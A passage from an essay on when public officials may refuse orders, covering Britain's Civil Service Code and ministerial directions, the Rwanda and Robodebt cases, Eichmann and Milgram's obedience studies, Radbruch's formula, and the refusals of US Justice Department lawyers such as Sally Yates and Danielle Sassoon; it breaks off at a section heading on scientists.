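Britain replaced Armstrong's note with a Civil Service Code in 1996. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gave the Code a basis in statute and made it part of officials' terms of employment. Officials must act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and must "comply with the law". Once a policy is decided, they may not frustrate it by declining to act on it. An official who thinks an instruction breaches the Code can complain to the independent Civil Service Commission, which can only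 make recommendations.

One clause requires officials to keep the confidence of current ministers while making sure that they could establish the same relationship with a future government. Yong (2026), in *The Civil Service*, describes impartiality as a promise to today's losers that the same machinery will work for them if they win next time. That promise gives officials a democratic reason to hold back from partisan work for a minister, but no reason to obstruct the minister's policy, since the next government will want its own policies carried out too.

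### Ministerial directions

Britain also has a formal way for an official to object to a decision without blocking it. The permanent secretary of a department is normally its accounting officer, who is personally responsible to Parliament for how it spends public money. When a minister wants to spend money in a way that worries the accounting officer, the procedure is as follows:

1. The accounting officer checks the proposal against four Treasury standards: regularity (whether Parliament has authorised the spending), propriety, value for money and feasibility.
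2. If it fails one of them, the accounting officer raises the problem with the minister, who may change or drop the plan.
3. If the minister wants to go ahead, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction.
4. The minister gives the direction, and the accounting officer carries it out. Responsibility for the decision passes to the minister, as the Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains.
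5. The government normally publishes the direction. If it has to stay confidential, the accounting officer shows it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament.

When a department's most senior official formally objects to a spending decision, the minister can still go ahead, but Parliament and the public learn of the objection. In June 2015 the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary objected to a £3 million grant for Kids Company, a children's charity in financial trouble. Ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed that August. In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the permanent secretary at the Home Office, told the home secretary, Priti Patel, that he lacked evidence the policy of sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough people to be value for money. She directed him to proceed. Labour cancelled the scheme in 2024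 before the government had forcibly removed anyone under it.

Ministers gave seven directions in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. The Institute for Government calculates that the average over the previous decade was fewer than three a year. Most of the 2020 directions covered emergency support for businesses during the pandemic, when nobody had time to show that the money would be well spent, so a high count is not a sign that officials are rebelling. The government's list, *Ministerial Directions*, has entries for every year from 2018 to 2026 but leaves out directions that are still confidential. The Treasury told Parliament in March 2026 that it does not publish information about those.

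A direction would suit Order A, the lawful but unwise cut, very well, because the accounting officer could object on value for money and the leader would have to overrule the objection in writing. The procedure is much less useful against Order B, because a cruel cut that saves money and is easy to carry out could meet all four standards. The official would then have only Armstrong's advice on conscience to follow, and would end up either complying or resigning.

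### The Rwanda case

The Rwanda scheme also produced the clearest British ruling on when officials must refuse an order. In June 2022 the European Court of Human Rights stopped the first flight by issuing interim measures, which are temporary instructions to leave things as they are while a case continues. The UK Supreme Court later ruled the policy unlawful because Rwanda might send refugees back to countries where they were in danger. In April 2024 Parliament responded with an act that declared Rwanda safe. Under section 5 of the act, only a minister, acting in person, could decide whether the United Kingdom would comply with an interim measure.

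The Cabinet Office then told officials that they would have to carry out the removal if a minister chose to ignore such a measure. The FDA, a union for senior civil servants, went to court, saying the instruction put its members in "an impossible position" (Dunton, 2024, *High Court rejects civil service union's Rwanda scheme challenge*). Ignoring the measure would break the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Code required officials to comply with the law.

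The union won several of the steps and lost the case. In his judgment, Mr Justice Chamberlain (2024), in *FDA, R (on the application of) v Minister for the Cabinet Office*, held that:

- Defying an interim measure in this way would clearly violate international law. The government had suggested that it might not.
- "The law" in the Code generally includes international law.
- In Britain, however, a treaty binds the state and becomes part of domestic law only when Parliament makes it so. Parliament had not done this for the duty to obey interim measures.
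- Section 5 let the minister choose to break that duty. If the Code allowed officials to refuse, it would frustrate what Parliament had intended.

The union's barrister had conceded that officials could not refuse if a statute required the minister to break international law. Chamberlain thought the same had to apply when a statute permitted it. Parliament had considered this exact situation and left the choice to a minister, who had to make it personally and answer for it. The union could say that permission is weaker than a command, and that ministers were free to amend the Code if they wanted officials to help break a treaty, but an official who refused would still have been taking that choice from the minister.

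Chamberlain also set out a general rule. If a minister's lawyers advise that a plan might be unlawful under domestic law, the minister may take the risk, and officials must carry it out. If the plan is *clearly* contrary to domestic law, officials must refuse, even if they would face no personal penalty for obeying. The first half covers Order C and the second covers Order D. British officials thus have a rule for Order C that American officials lack, although someone still has to decide when a doubtful order becomes clearly unlawful.

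The judgment came out on 5 July 2024, the morning after Labour won the general election, so no official ever had to act on it.

### Robodebt

Allowing ministers to take legal risks makes sense only if officials tell them what the risks are. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, senior officials failed to do so. From 2015 the government used tax records to look for people who had received too much in benefits. It estimated what each person had earned as:

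assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. Entitlement depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, which for this person was zero while on benefits. The formula would instead assign A$1,000 of income to each of those fortnights, and the agency would demand repayment unless the person could prove the figure wrong. The government raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in November 2019.

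A Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that its method of averaging income did not fit the legislation. Officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, in an early briefing that the law might have to change. The proposal that reached the cabinet indicated that no new legislation was needed, and did not make clear that the scheme relied on averaging. Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible for payments, knew the proposal was misleading and kept silent because she knew Morrison wanted it. Holmes also found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In 2018 an outside law firm produced draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials never asked for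 a final version.

Officials could have prevented this without resisting an order. The lawyers had done their job, and their superiors needed only to follow Armstrong's rule that officials must not withhold relevant information. Australian department heads serve fixed terms that a prime minister can cut short, which may have made silence more tempting. But many of the officials below them had secure jobs and didn't pursue the matter either, so job security alone doesn't produce frank advice.

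### Plans to replace senior officials

In Britain the main challenge to the bargain comes from Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage. Newspapers reported in March 2026 that it planned to dismiss the top two tiers of every department and replace them with political appointees, outsiders and more sympathetic officials. Danny Kruger, who leads its preparations for government, has since published a paper, *Fixing the Centre*. He would abolish the post of cabinet secretary, remove protections in the 2010 Act, and let ministers appoint and dismiss senior officials.

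Towler notes in *Call time* that Kruger's paper opens with Armstrong's statement that the civil service has no separate constitutional personality. The quotation supports Kruger's claim that officials should not block ministers. It supports the rest of his plan less well, because Armstrong also described a non-political career service that "potential future Ministers" could trust.

The evidence that British officials are blocking ministers is weak. Kruger cited a lecture by Yong as a sign that officials were preparing to resist, but Yong had discussed resistance only hypothetically and concluded that it would have little or no democratic legitimacy. PCS, a civil service union, did promise to "embolden members to challenge Reform". Keenan and Thomas, in *Danny Kruger will only fix the centre of government*, reply that any official who would not serve an elected government should lose their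 job. They also think Kruger has misunderstood why ministers feel powerless, which they attribute to authority being scattered across Whitehall rather than hoarded by officials.

Ministers can already remove senior officials fairly easily. Liz Truss's government pushed out the head of the Treasury, Tom Scholar, within days of taking office in 2022. Keir Starmer's government dismissed Olly Robbins, the top official at the Foreign Office, after it emerged that someone had overruled Peter Mandelson's failed security vetting, according to the Institute for Government's *Key moments during Keir Starmer's premiership, July 2024–July 2026* (2026). Yong thinks a hostile government could restructure departments and sideline their staff mostly without new legislation, and that the civil service would eventually give in.

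Supporters of political appointments can point to Germany, where the top two ranks in federal ministries are political posts and the state functions well. Keenan, in *Reform UK's reported civil service purge plan would be a big mistake*, answers that the German system developed over two centuries, whereas a mass dismissal would destroy experience overnight and lead lower-ranking officials to conclude that promotion depends on their beliefs. The German example weakens Yong's point about today's losers, since an opposition that wins there can bring in its own people. But those appointees still need competent staff beneath them who will tell them when a plan is unlawful.

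Others want to strengthen the bargain. Australia amended its Public Service Act in 2024 to stop ministers directing department heads on individual staffing decisions. In Britain, the Institute for Government has drafted a bill that would describe the civil service as part of the state. Its first duty would be to serve the current government, and its second would be to maintain its ability to serve the next one. Yong reports that the institute borrowed this idea of stewardship from New Zealand. The second duty would give officials a legal reason to object if a minister depleted the department's expertise, but no right to refuse the minister's policies.

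## Obedience, conscience and administrative evil

Under the Westminster rules, an official who receives a cruel but lawful order must carry it out or resign. The best-known argument for allowing officials more than that draws on the great crimes of twentieth-century states, above all the Holocaust. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state can't commit crimes on a vast scale unless many officials cooperate.
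2. Hierarchy and routine hide from each official what their own part contributes, so ordinary people will cooperate without feeling that they are doing wrong.
3. The superiors who ordered the crime won't stop it, and the courts may not either.
4. Officials must therefore keep the ability, and the right, to refuse.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since people had to draw up the lists, schedule the trains and guard the camps. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

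### Eichmann as a clerk

Adolf Eichmann was the SS lieutenant colonel who organised the transport of millions of Jews to their deaths. Israeli agents seized him in Argentina in 1960, and a court in Jerusalem tried him in 1961. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), the political theorist Hannah Arendt described a diligent careerist who talked in clichés and seemed unable to see another person's point of view. She called this "the banality of evil", meaning that the man was banal, not the crime. She wrote that the trouble with Eichmann was that so many people were like him, and that they were "terribly and terrifyingly normal" (quoted in The Forward's *Maybe Eichmann Wasn't So Banal*). Arendt did not think this excused him. She believed that adults who obey a government are supporting it, and that the court was right to sentence him to death.

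Guy Adams and Danny Balfour, American scholars of public administration, applied a similar idea to their own field in *Unmasking Administrative Evil*. They argue that people in normal professional roles can do grave harm without knowing they are doing anything wrong. They partly blame "technical rationality", the habit of judging work by its efficiency and leaving its purpose to others. In the worst cases, which they call moral inversion, people come to see the harm as good. Governing, a magazine about American state and local government, adds three examples, all of which happened under elected governments: the internment of Japanese Americans, the Jim Crow segregation laws and the poisoned water supply in Flint, Michigan.

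*Administrative evil and moral disengagement* (Einolf, 2025) found some support for moral inversion in the testimony of torturers before South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. But the commission could grant amnesty only for acts with a political objective, so the witnesses had good reason to say they had believed in what they were doing. The theory also has a practical weakness. A reasonable observer usually recognises administrative evil "well after the fact", according to the publisher's summary of *Unmasking Administrative Evil*, so telling officials to refuse it may not help them much at the time.

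### Eichmann as a believer

The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth challenged Arendt's portrait of Eichmann in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (German 2011, English 2014). She used Eichmann's private notes from Argentina and his 1957 interviews with Willem Sassen, a Dutch Nazi journalist. In one interview, quoted in a Chapman University review, Eichmann said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews in their statistics. According to The Irish Times, Stangneth suggests that Eichmann was playing the part of an insignificant bureaucrat in the Jerusalem courtroom, and that his performance may have deceived Arendt.

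Deception can't be the whole explanation, because *Life* magazine had printed long extracts from the interviews in 1960, and the Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers* argues that they were important to Arendt's own attempts to understand Eichmann. But Arendt seems to have been wrong about his commitment. Even Tikkun's *The Disfigured Self*, which defends the book's argument, concedes this.

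The first premise survives, because the Holocaust needed thousands of cooperating officials whatever Eichmann believed. The second also survives as a claim about lower-ranking people, such as the railway clerk who priced the tickets, though it needs better evidence than one man near the top. The conclusion is harder to defend, because Eichmann did resist his superiors. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, point out that he disobeyed Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, when he thought Himmler was not committed enough to extermination. Eichmann was acting on conviction, and the order he disobeyed was more humane than what he wanted. Anyone who argues that officials should follow their conscience therefore has to address what those officials believe is right.

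### Milgram's experiments

The most famous evidence for the second premise comes from an experiment at Yale. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men, including postal clerks, teachers and labourers, for what they thought was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an actor the "learner", whom the experimenter strapped into a chair in the next room. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next higher of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

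The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and fell silent after 315. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men continued to 450. Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about one person in a hundred would go that far. Many of the men sweated, trembled or laughed uncontrollably as they continued, although they faced no penalty for refusing.

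Milgram ran more than twenty versions, and the results varied enormously. Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent went to the end. Some of the versions were:

| What changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The participant reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| First study (learner in another room, pounds on the wall) | 26 of 40 |
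| A drab office in the town of Bridgeport replaces Yale | 19 of 40 |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Small differences between versions of Milgram's experiment mean little, since the number of participants who went to the end fell from 26 to 20 when he repeated one version with different actors. The large differences are more informative, and two of them bear directly on government offices. Hardly anyone went along after two colleagues had refused. Nearly everyone went along when another person operated the switch, and an official who compiles a list or checks a form is normally in the same position as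 those participants.

Ethical rules now prevent psychologists from repeating Milgram's full procedure. Jerry Burger published a partial replication in 2009 that stopped everyone at 150 volts, because 79 percent of Milgram's participants who passed that point had continued to the end. In Burger's study, 70 percent were willing to continue past it, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's most comparable version. Seeing another person refuse made little difference in Burger's study, where 63 percent were still willing to continue, but his participants saw only one person refuse, while Milgram's saw two.

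### Why people went along

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants kept giving shocks because they identified with the experimenter and with science and believed the work was worth doing, not because they obeyed blindly. They note that participants tended to continue when told that the experiment required it, but typically refused when ordered to. In their analysis, participants gave the most shocks in the versions of the study that encouraged them to identify with the experimenter.

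If they are right, the main danger is enthusiasm for a cause that makes cruelty look like service, and warning officials against blind obedience does not address it. That would fit Stangneth's account of Eichmann very well.

Their evidence is mixed, however. Haslam and Reicher cite the lower figure in Bridgeport as a sign that people identified less with an unknown institute than with Yale, but location is not among the eight factors that Haslam and colleagues found to matter. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports three later experiments that tested whether people would go further for neuroscience than for social science. Participants did so in the first two experiments but not in the third.

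*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to recordings of 136 of the original sessions and found that no fully obedient participant had followed the whole memory-test procedure. Obedient participants broke its rules in 48.4 percent of the shock sequences, most often by reading out the next question over the learner's screams. Those who eventually refused had broken them in 30.6 percent before they stopped. This raises a problem for the idea that participants obeyed because they cared about the science, since people who did would presumably have tried to follow the procedure, although a believer under severe stress might also have made mistakes.

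Researchers also dispute whether the participants thought the shocks were real. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied interviews from just after the sessions, and The Psychologist reports that most participants doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. But a reanalysis in Scientific American found that they overwhelmingly said they had believed in the set-up. Both findings rely on participants' own accounts after the fact, and those who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to say they had seen through the set-up.

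None of this settles why people obeyed, but the argument about officials may only require that the arrangement of the work changed how many refused. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, accepts that such influences exist but argues that Milgram adjusted the procedure and edited his film to make obedience look more universal than it was. The experiments are also a limited guide to government because Milgram's participants had minutes to decide and nobody to consult, whereas officials usually have weeks and colleagues. Officials can, however, lose their jobs, a risk the participants did not face.

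### Radbruch's formula and Order B

If officials may sometimes refuse on grounds of conscience, they need a standard for when. Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher who had been justice minister in Germany's Weimar Republic, proposed one after the war. He blamed the principle that "a law is a law" for leaving German lawyers defenceless against criminal statutes. (According to Morris (2016), in *Accommodating Nazi Tyranny*, Radbruch also excused judges of the Nazi era.)

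Radbruch (1946), in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, starts from a presumption in favour of obedience. Even an unjust statute normally binds, because people need to know what the law is, and that certainty is itself part of justice. He then makes two exceptions:

- A statute must give way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. Radbruch admits that nobody can draw this line more sharply.
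- A statute is not law at all when its makers deliberately betray equality, which he considers the core of justice. His examples include Nazi statutes that treated some human beings as subhuman.

Order B, the lawful but gravely unjust benefits cut, probably meets neither condition. Some recipients will go hungry, which is a serious injustice, but Radbruch's presumption is meant to cover serious injustices. If the leader is trying to save money and treats everyone in the group alike, he is not deliberately betraying equality. The answer changes if the leader picked the group because of its ethnicity and wanted its members to suffer. In the United States, however, the constitutional guarantee of equal protection already forbids that, so the order would be close to Order D. The formula therefore adds little unless courts have stopped enforcing such guarantees.

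Radbruch also did not want every judge to set statutes aside, and reserved that power for higher courts and legislatures. A benefits official could hardly claim a power he denied to ordinary judges. But refusing to carry out an order oneself is different from declaring it void for everyone, and Radbruch's formula can support an official who refuses openly.

Radbruch was surprisingly lenient toward subordinates. A court had condemned two executioner's assistants to death, one of whom had taken part in 931 executions in less than a year. Radbruch argued that an executioner has no duty to check whether a sentence is lawful, and that the law can't punish him for failing to resign. This is almost the reverse of the argument for conscience in office, at least on the question of criminal guilt. Later German courts were stricter. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice drew on Radbruch's formula when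 it upheld the convictions of two East German border guards who had shot a man at the Berlin Wall, even though East German law had appeared to permit the shooting.

### Extreme cases and ordinary government

One objection to the whole argument is that the Holocaust is a poor guide to ordinary administration. Most orders are nothing like a deportation order, and an official who judges every order by Eichmann's example may mistake an ordinary policy, such as a budget cut, for a grave wrong. In a working democracy, people can also challenge a bad decision in court or vote out the leader who made it.

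The reply is that democracies commit grave wrongs too, sometimes with the courts' approval. In 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the removal of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. The Census Bureau supplied tables showing where they lived. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in 1944, so an official who objected after that had a moral case but no legal one, as under Order B. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the law supported anyone who objected. The objection rules out a general licence to follow one's conscience, but not a narrow exception for wrongs of this kind.

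### Desegregation and the wrong conscience

Officials have also resisted policies that were plainly just. In July 1948 President Truman ordered equal treatment and opportunity in the armed forces. Army leaders said that integration would damage efficiency, and Kenneth Royall, the army secretary, told the president's committee that the army was not an instrument for social evolution. The army kept a 10 percent limit on Black recruits until 1950 and did not dissolve its last all-Black units until 1954. Sincerity does not distinguish these army leaders, or many of the Southern officials who defied the Supreme Court over schools, from the 65 Justice Department lawyers who protested in 1969 because desegregation was going too slowly.

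Radbruch's emphasis on equality distinguishes them, since segregation deliberately denied equality. But this standard helps only if officials apply it correctly, which a committed segregationist would not do.

A better reply is to limit what conscience permits. An officer who could not in good conscience command an integrated unit might have asked openly for another post, and integration would have gone ahead without him. The army's leaders instead kept the policy from taking full effect across the army. A right to refuse personally does little damage to a just policy, because other people will usually do the work, but it may also do little to stop an unjust one if the leader can find willing replacements.

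### Removing the people who would refuse

Leaders who plan something terrible can first replace the officials who might resist. In April 1933, a little over two months after Hitler became chancellor, a new law let the government dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents from the civil service. By the time the deportations began, many of the people most likely to object had been out of government for years.

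The purge was incomplete, partly because nobody can reliably predict who will refuse. Georg Duckwitz, a German official in occupied Copenhagen, had joined the Nazi party in 1932. In September 1943 he warned Danish politicians that the Germans were about to round up the country's Jews, and Danes ferried more than 7,000 people to Sweden. Arendt thought that open Danish resistance had also weakened the resolve of other German officials there. That resembles Milgram's version with two refusing colleagues, although Burger's result suggests that a single example may not do much.

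The objection is still largely right about timing. A right to refuse does little good if a leader can first dismiss the officials likely to use it, so they need protection against dismissal before anyone has given a terrible order. At that stage, critics can reasonably point out that the protection mostly helps officials who are resisting nothing worse than Order A.

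## Government lawyers and scientists

Government lawyers and scientists who refuse an order can often cite a standard that other people wrote, while an official who refuses on grounds of conscience can cite only a personal judgment. Suppose the leader wants the benefits agency to defend a cut with a claim that its staff know to be false. A general manager may find this distasteful, but a lawyer who makes the claim in court can lose the right to practise, and an analyst who alters figures to support it has committed research misconduct.

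A professional duty can therefore give government lawyers and scientists a reason for refusal that generalist officials lack. But that reason applies mostly to what the professionals themselves sign, tell a court or report as a finding, and much less to what the government then decides to do.

### Where a lawyer's duty comes from

American lawyers need a licence, and the courts that grant it also write the rules of conduct. Most states use some version of the Model Rules, which the American Bar Association drafted with private practice in mind, according to Open Casebook's *The Ethics of Client Representation for State Attorneys General*. In 1998 Congress required Justice Department lawyers to follow state ethics rules "to the same extent and in the same manner" as other lawyers (quoted in Campaign Legal Center 2026). Stephen Gillers, a legal ethics scholar, argues in *Because They Are Lawyers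 First* (2023) that these rules can restrain a president without violating the separation of powers, because courts make them under their own authority.

The Model Rules that bear most on refusing an order are these:

- Candour. Lawyers may not knowingly make a false statement to a court, and must disclose controlling precedent that hurts their side.
- Arguments. Every claim needs a basis that is not frivolous, though a good-faith argument for changing the law is enough.
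- Unlawful conduct. Lawyers may not help a client do something they know to be criminal or fraudulent.
- Reporting up. A lawyer who knows that someone in an organisation is breaking the law, in a way likely to do it serious harm, must normally take the matter to a higher authority there.
- Withdrawal. Lawyers must withdraw if carrying on would break the law or the rules, and may withdraw if they find the client's course repugnant. A judge can order them to stay on.

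These rules justify fewer refusals than one might expect. Stopping benefits in breach of a statute is unlawful but normally neither criminal nor fraudulent, so the ban on assisting crime or fraud may not apply even to Order D. A lawyer's better ground for refusing Order D is that the statute is clear and leaves no honest argument to make. Under Order C, where the meaning of "good cause" is disputable, a junior lawyer has little professional ground for refusing. The Model Rules protect subordinates who follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. If a lawyer does withdraw from the case, the agency can assign another.

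### Who the client is

Lawyers owe their clients loyalty, but the commentary on the Model Rules does not settle who a government lawyer's client is. It allows that the client may be an agency, a branch of government or the government as a whole. Each answer gives a different person the last word:

- If the client is the agency, the lawyer follows its head, even when the White House disagrees.
- If it is the president, the lawyer follows the president's instructions within the law.
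- If it is the government as a whole, Congress's statutes count as the client's wishes too.
- If it is the public, the lawyer has to work out what the public interest requires.

In *Government Lawyers' Ethics in a System of Checks and Balances*, Geoffrey Miller (1987) argues against the last answer. People disagree about what the public interest is, so a lawyer who claims to serve it will in practice serve a personal idea of it. The Constitution deals with that disagreement by dividing power among institutions, and Congress and the courts can defend their own positions. Miller argues that a lawyer in the executive branch should therefore normally defer to the lawful chain of command. He is applying the usurpation argument to lawyers, but only when the commands they receive are lawful.

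Steven Berenson defends the duty to the public in *Public Lawyers* (2000), partly because statutes and court decisions give lawyers some guidance about what the public interest is. Richard Painter, who was chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, goes further in *Avoision* (2025). He argues that the client is the law itself, and that lawyers must advance its best interpretation rather than whichever one allows a superior to act. Miller's objection also applies here, though less strongly, since lawyers disagree about the law too. But Wendel, another legal ethics scholar, points out that legal argument admits only certain kinds of reasons, such as consistency and generality, so a lawyer's personal opposition to a policy does not count.

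Painter's view suits advice better than advocacy. In court, an opponent answers the government's lawyer and a judge decides, so a weak but honest argument does little harm. Confidential advice may never reach an opponent or a judge. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that an interrogation method was not torture unless it caused pain like that of organ failure or death. The checks on which Miller relies did not work until someone leaked the opinion two years later, because Congress and the courts had not seen it.

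### Sally Yates and the travel ban

On 27 January 2017 President Trump barred most travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries for 90 days. Sally Yates, whom President Obama had appointed deputy attorney general, was running the Justice Department until the Senate confirmed a new attorney general. On 30 January she told the department's lawyers not to defend the order. She wrote that her job was to take positions that were legally defensible and also reflected the department's best view of the law, and that she was not convinced the order was lawful. Trump dismissed her that evening, and her replacement told the lawyers to defend it.

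Yates later told senators that defending the order would have required the department to argue that it had nothing to do with religion, which she did not believe. She had considered resigning, but thought that would protect her own integrity and not the department's.

National Review objected that officials who cannot carry out a president's policy should resign rather than "stand in open defiance", because the voters had elected Trump and not Yates. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who had run the department's Office of Legal Counsel under Bush, argued that attorneys general customarily defend a president's order if they can make a reasonable argument for it, and that Yates had not said that no such argument existed. The Office of Legal Counsel had approved the order's form and legality, although Yates pointed out that its review did not consider what Trump's team had said about the order's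 purpose.

The first travel ban was Order C when Yates acted, and later court rulings do not settle who was right. Courts blocked that ban within days, but in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a substantially revised version by 5 to 4.

The duty of candour could have excused Yates from making an argument she thought dishonest, but she needed the authority of her post to stop every other lawyer in the department from making one they thought honest. Congress puts the department's litigation under the attorney general's direction. If Strauss is right that a president may oversee such an officer but not decide for her, the decision was Yates's until Trump removed her. That legal argument is respectable, but her democratic claim was weak because the president who had chosen her had left office.

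### Danielle Sassoon and the Adams prosecution

In September 2024 a grand jury indicted Eric Adams, the mayor of New York, on bribery and campaign finance charges, which he denied. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered prosecutors in Manhattan to drop the case but keep the option of reviving it. Bove had not assessed the strength of the evidence but argued, as Lawfare recounts, that the prosecution had interfered with the mayor's re-election campaign and was distracting him from illegal immigration and violent crime.

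Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney, refused to drop the mayor's indictment. She was a career prosecutor whom the new administration had put in charge three weeks earlier. In her letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi, *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025), she asked for a meeting and offered to resign if Bondi would not reconsider. Sassoon wrote that the mayor's lawyers had in effect offered his help with immigration enforcement in exchange for dismissal. She also noted that prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop an indictment, and that she could find no good-faith argument for requesting it.

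In *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III*, Bove (2025) accepted Sassoon's resignation and accused her of pursuing "a politically motivated prosecution despite an express instruction to dismiss the case". He denied any bargain and rejected the idea that prosecutors uphold the Constitution by disobeying an elected president's policy. At least five other career prosecutors had resigned by 14 February, according to Senate Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025). Scotten, in *Resignation Letter from Assistant United States Attorney*, noted that nobody had asked him to file the motion, but agreed with Sassoon that nobody should file it.

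Partisanship is an unlikely explanation, because Sassoon had clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia and Hagan Scotten for Chief Justice Roberts. Attachment to their own case is more plausible. The Associated Press (2025) reported on unsealed messages and drafts that show the prosecutors trying to save a case they had spent a long time building.

Bove was right that the executive decides whom to prosecute, and prosecutors do drop strong cases for policy reasons. If Sassoon had objected only that the evidence was good, she would have had no better claim to refuse than an official who dislikes Order A. Her professional reason was that she would have had to sign a request she believed improper and justify it to a judge.

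Lawyers from Washington filed the motion the next day. In April Judge Dale Ho dismissed the charges permanently, so that the government could not use the threat of reviving them to pressure the mayor. He wrote that everything about the case "smacks of a bargain", but recognised that a court cannot make the government prosecute.

Yates and Sassoon both objected openly and lost their posts within days. But Yates tried to set the position of a whole department, and the president had to remove her before it would defend his order. Sassoon refused only to sign the motion herself, which left her superiors free to find someone else who would. Her kind of refusal limits an elected leader's authority much less, and it can still work as a warning, since the judge learned from the resignations that something might be wrong with the motion.

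### Zealous advocacy and bar discipline

A week before Sassoon's refusal, Bondi had tried to prevent conduct like Yates's. In the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Zealous Advocacy on Behalf of the United States* (2025), she threatened to discipline or dismiss lawyers who refuse to make "good-faith arguments" because of personal political views. She wrote that their discretion does not let them replace the judgments "that prevailed in the election" with their own. According to Lawfare, the policy ended a widespread practice of letting lawyers decline to sign briefs on moral grounds.

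The memo, read literally, does not conflict with any bar rule, because lawyers have no professional duty to refuse to make a good-faith argument. The difficulty is who decides whether an argument is in good faith. In April 2025 Erez Reuveni, a career immigration lawyer, admitted to a judge that the government should not have deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador. An immigration official had already said the same in a sworn statement, yet the department suspended Reuveni and then fired him for failing to advocate zealously. Lawyers who try to avoid being fired by being less than candid with a judge risk losing their licences.

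The risk of losing a law licence can deter government lawyers from misconduct only if someone enforces the professional rules. In March 2026 the Justice Department proposed a regulation under which the attorney general could review complaints against its lawyers first and ask state bars to suspend their own investigations, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Pushes to Sideline State Bar Ethics Investigations* (2026) reported. America First Legal's *Comment Urging DOJ To Strengthen Proposed Rule* (2026) supports the proposal and asks for it to go further, arguing that activists use bar complaints to frighten government lawyers. The New York City Bar Association's *Comment on the Department of Justice's Proposed Rule Regarding State Bar Complaints* calls it unlawful. CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%* gives the inspector general's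 figure for a two-year period, but complaints would be expected to rise whichever side is right.

Internal review has protected department lawyers before. In 2009 the department's ethics office found that two lawyers who wrote the interrogation advice had committed misconduct. The finding would have meant referring them to their state bars, but a senior career official overruled it.

The department has also sued to stop the disciplinary case against Jeffrey Clark. In December 2020 Clark, then an assistant attorney general, drafted a letter falsely telling Georgia officials that the department had found significant concerns about the election there. His superiors refused to send it. A disciplinary board has recommended disbarring him, but the District of Columbia's highest court had not ruled as of July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jeff Clark's yearslong disbarment fight tests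 reach of DC Bar*. The Department of Justice (2026) argues in its complaint that the authorities are punishing him for trying to persuade his superiors.

That argument deserves some weight, because lawyers who can lose their licences over a rejected draft may stop writing candid ones. But Clark's draft was a false statement meant for outsiders. *Blanche Is Targeting the D.C. Bar to Remove Ethical Guardrails* (Cummings, 2026) describes the suit as part of a wider campaign to disable the local bar. Twenty state attorneys general oppose the suit, according to Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*.

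A ruling in a related case supports both sides' concerns. While he was interim US attorney in Washington, Ed Martin told Georgetown's law school that he would not hire its students until it stopped teaching and promoting diversity, equity and inclusion. The disciplinary office charged him with violating his oath to the Constitution. Raw Story's *MAGA ex-prosecutor's bid to evade bar charges blows up* (2026) reports that Judge Christopher Cooper refused on 24 November 2026 to let Martin move the case to federal court. But Cooper warned that bar investigations should not hamper prosecutors merely because of an administration's enforcement priorities, and urged the local board to consider Martin's claim of immunity early.

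That same month the department told staff to generally avoid citing ABA materials, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ urges 'extreme caution' as it escalates war* (2026). This doesn't change the lawyers' duties, because the binding rules are the ones courts have adopted.

### What scientists may refuse

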